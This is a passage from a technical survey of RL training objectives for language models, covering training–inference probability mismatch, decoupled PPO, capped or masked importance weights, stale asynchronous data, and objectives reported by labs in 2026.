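Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found a regularity in these errors. The odds of a token are its probability divided by the probability of all other tokens. If the training software's odds are c times the inference software's, then

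k = p + (1 − p) · c

where p is the training software's probability. In their measurements, the spread of ln c was nearly the same for confident and unconfident tokens. But the same c has very different effects on the ratio. With c = 3, k is 2.98 for a token with p = 0.01 and only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. Numerical noise therefore produces extreme ratios mainly on rare tokens, the ones that ratio clipping already treats most harshly.

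### Separating the sampling policy from the clipping centre

One could put π_sample in the denominator of the usual clipped objective. The ratios would then include rounding errors as well as the update, so they would no longer start at 1. A good token with k = 1.3 would be past an upper limit of 1.2 before the first step and would get no gradient. One with k = 0.7 could become 71% more likely before reaching the limit.

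Decoupled PPO, which Zheng and colleagues credit to Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, gives the two tasks to two policies. In the notation used here, each token contributes

k · min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The weight k corrects for the policy that generated the sample, and clipping limits how far the update moves from π_old. Because k is never negative, the weighted clipped objective is still a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, now corrected for the sampling policy. Like PPO's objective, it is not a lower bound on the return, because k corrects for the choice of the current token but not for the text before it.

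Zheng and colleagues tested these parts in experiments that took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They made the mismatch deliberately large by generating text at 8-bit precision and training at 16-bit. Their algorithm, MiniRL, uses the full ratio π_new/π_sample as a fixed weight, capped at 5. It drops a token's gradient by PPO's rule, with limits of 0.8 and 1.27 on r. The number of gradient steps per batch made a large difference:

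- **One step:** The version with the weight was the most stable and scored highest. Without the weight, training soon collapsed and entropy dropped sharply. Clipping plays no part here, because r is always 1.
- **Two or four steps:** Training collapsed early if they removed either clipping or Routing Replay.
- **Eight steps:** Replaying the experts chosen by the training software was no longer enough, as it already hadn't been at four. Replaying the experts chosen by the inference software kept training stable.

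This is some of the clearest evidence that clipping prevents collapse in language models, and also that it can't replace the correction for mismatch. A drawback of Routing Replay is that it trains the model with experts the model would not have chosen. It also brought no gain with one step per batch. Qi and colleagues trained a model from the same family stably without it, using their divergence-based mask, and GSPO didn't need it either.

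The weight matters less when the two programs agree. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) reports that with one update per group of responses, the weights stayed close to 1 and never reached the clipping range.

### Capping and masking the mismatch

Yu and colleagues calculated that, for a mixture-of-experts model after training, weighting by the exact k makes the bound on the gradient's squared error more than twenty times as large as using no weights. A few tokens on which the two programs disagree sharply cause nearly all of this increase. Engineers therefore limit the weight and accept some bias.

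| Method | Weight on the token |
|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling | k, but at most a fixed cap |
| IcePop | k inside a fixed interval, otherwise zero |
| KPop | zero if the KL divergence between the programs, for this token against all others, is above a threshold |
| Calibrated importance sampling | k, but at most 1 + λ(1 − p) |

The last method is Yu and colleagues' own. With λ = 2, its cap is 2.98 for a token with p = 0.01 and 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. At either cap, the token's odds differ by a factor of 3. The method had the best average score over five mathematics benchmarks on all three models tested. The gain can be lost, however, if the cap for tokens with p very close to 1 becomes finer than the precision at which the program stores log-probabilities. Without a floor to prevent this, the average score fell from 34.8 to 29.0.

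Other groups drop whole responses. The length problem returns here because the product of the mismatch ratios grows or shrinks exponentially with length, so no fixed threshold suits all responses. *P1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for physics olympiad problems, therefore applies its threshold to the geometric mean of these ratios, as GSPO does.

According to *CARM* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 applies such a mask only to responses with negative advantages. *CARM* compares this with masking responses with either positive or negative advantages, using a model with nine billion parameters. The model scored 75.6% on three years of AIME problems and 50.6% on a programming benchmark when the mask covered both, against 60.3% and 42.2% when it covered only negative advantages. Both versions used *CARM*'s own measure of mismatch, so the result doesn't show that DeepSeek's rule works badly with DeepSeek's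 measure.

GSPO can have the same problem. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* suggests that GSPO could use the inference software's probabilities directly, since errors on single tokens matter less to the whole response. But ln k, averaged over generated tokens, is minus the KL divergence between the two programs. If that divergence exceeds 0.0003 per token, a typical bad response falls below GSPO's lower limit before the first gradient step.

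### Stale data

The sampling policy can also differ from the current one because it is older. Asynchronous systems save time by generating responses and training at the same time. The weights may change several times before a long response reaches the training software, and different versions of the model may have written different parts of it. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists stale data, asynchronous training and software mismatch as causes of collapse.

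Decoupling also helps here. Suppose a good token had probability 0.1 under the old policy that sampled it and now has probability 0.2. Its ratio to the sampling policy is already 2, so under PPO it would contribute no gradient, even though the current update hasn't changed its probability. If the clipping range is centred on the most recent policy instead, the token can still contribute, with a weight of 2 to correct for its having been sampled from the older policy.

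There is also a limit to what any clipping rule can do with mixed data. If two old versions differ by a TV of 0.3 in some state, no new policy can be within 0.1 of both. Centring the range on the recent policy avoids this conflict, but the distance between that policy and the data remains. By the triangle inequality,

TV(π_new, π_sample) ≤ TV(π_new, π_recent) + TV(π_recent, π_sample)

Clipping acts only on the first term on the right. The second term was fixed before the update began, and engineers can reduce it only by discarding old responses or generating new ones sooner.

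Token weights don't remove the second term either. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) proves this with responses of two tokens. Suppose the sampling policy chose a certain first token with probability 0.5, the current policy chooses it with probability 0.001, and both always follow it with the same second token. The second token's ratio is exactly 1, so it looks like fresh data, yet the current policy reaches that point 500 times less often than the sampling policy did. This mismatch can be arbitrarily large while the ratio stays at 1. We can only detect the mismatch with the product of the ratios up to that point, and using that product brings back the variance.

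A stricter mask can still help in practice. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a run that clipped ratios at 0.8 and 1.28 and also gave zero gradient to any token whose ratio was too far from 1, regardless of the sign of its advantage. The model in this run kept improving past 75 iterations. The comparison run used importance weights alone.

### What laboratories report using in 2026

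The technical reports for recent open-weight models show no agreement on one objective. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula in which each token contributes

clip( r, lower limit, upper limit ) · ( R − the group's mean reward ) − τ · ( ln r )²

Moonshot's rule omits PPO's minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so the reward term loses its gradient whenever a token's log-ratio leaves a fixed interval, whether the token's advantage is positive or negative. Moonshot says it uses the rule to limit the drift that differences between training and inference software amplify, and it found the rule essential for stability in long tasks with many tool calls.

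PPO failed without the minimum in Wang, He and colleagues' robot experiments, but the second term in Moonshot's formula provides a remedy by pulling every token's ratio back towards 1, inside or outside the interval. For small changes, the average of (ln r)² is about twice the KL divergence from the old policy. The term therefore resembles the penalty in the TRPO theorem more closely than GRPO's usual penalty does, because GRPO's measures divergence from the reference model. Moonshot treats τ as a setting to tune and doesn't derive it from a bound.

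According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still uses GRPO to train separate specialist models for different domains, with settings close to those in its earlier work. But for V4 it entirely replaced the next stage of its previous pipeline, reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, with on-policy distillation, in which a model generates its own responses and learns to match a teacher model's token probabilities.

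Response-level ratios are also in use. *Glasseek* (2026), an openly documented recipe for training search agents, bases its objective on GSPO and keeps the geometric mean of the token ratios.

The choice among these objectives may matter less than the attention it gets suggests. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek deliberately introduced no new post-training algorithm. It put nearly all its effort into generating tasks, building environments and filtering data, and it attributes essentially all the improvement to that work.
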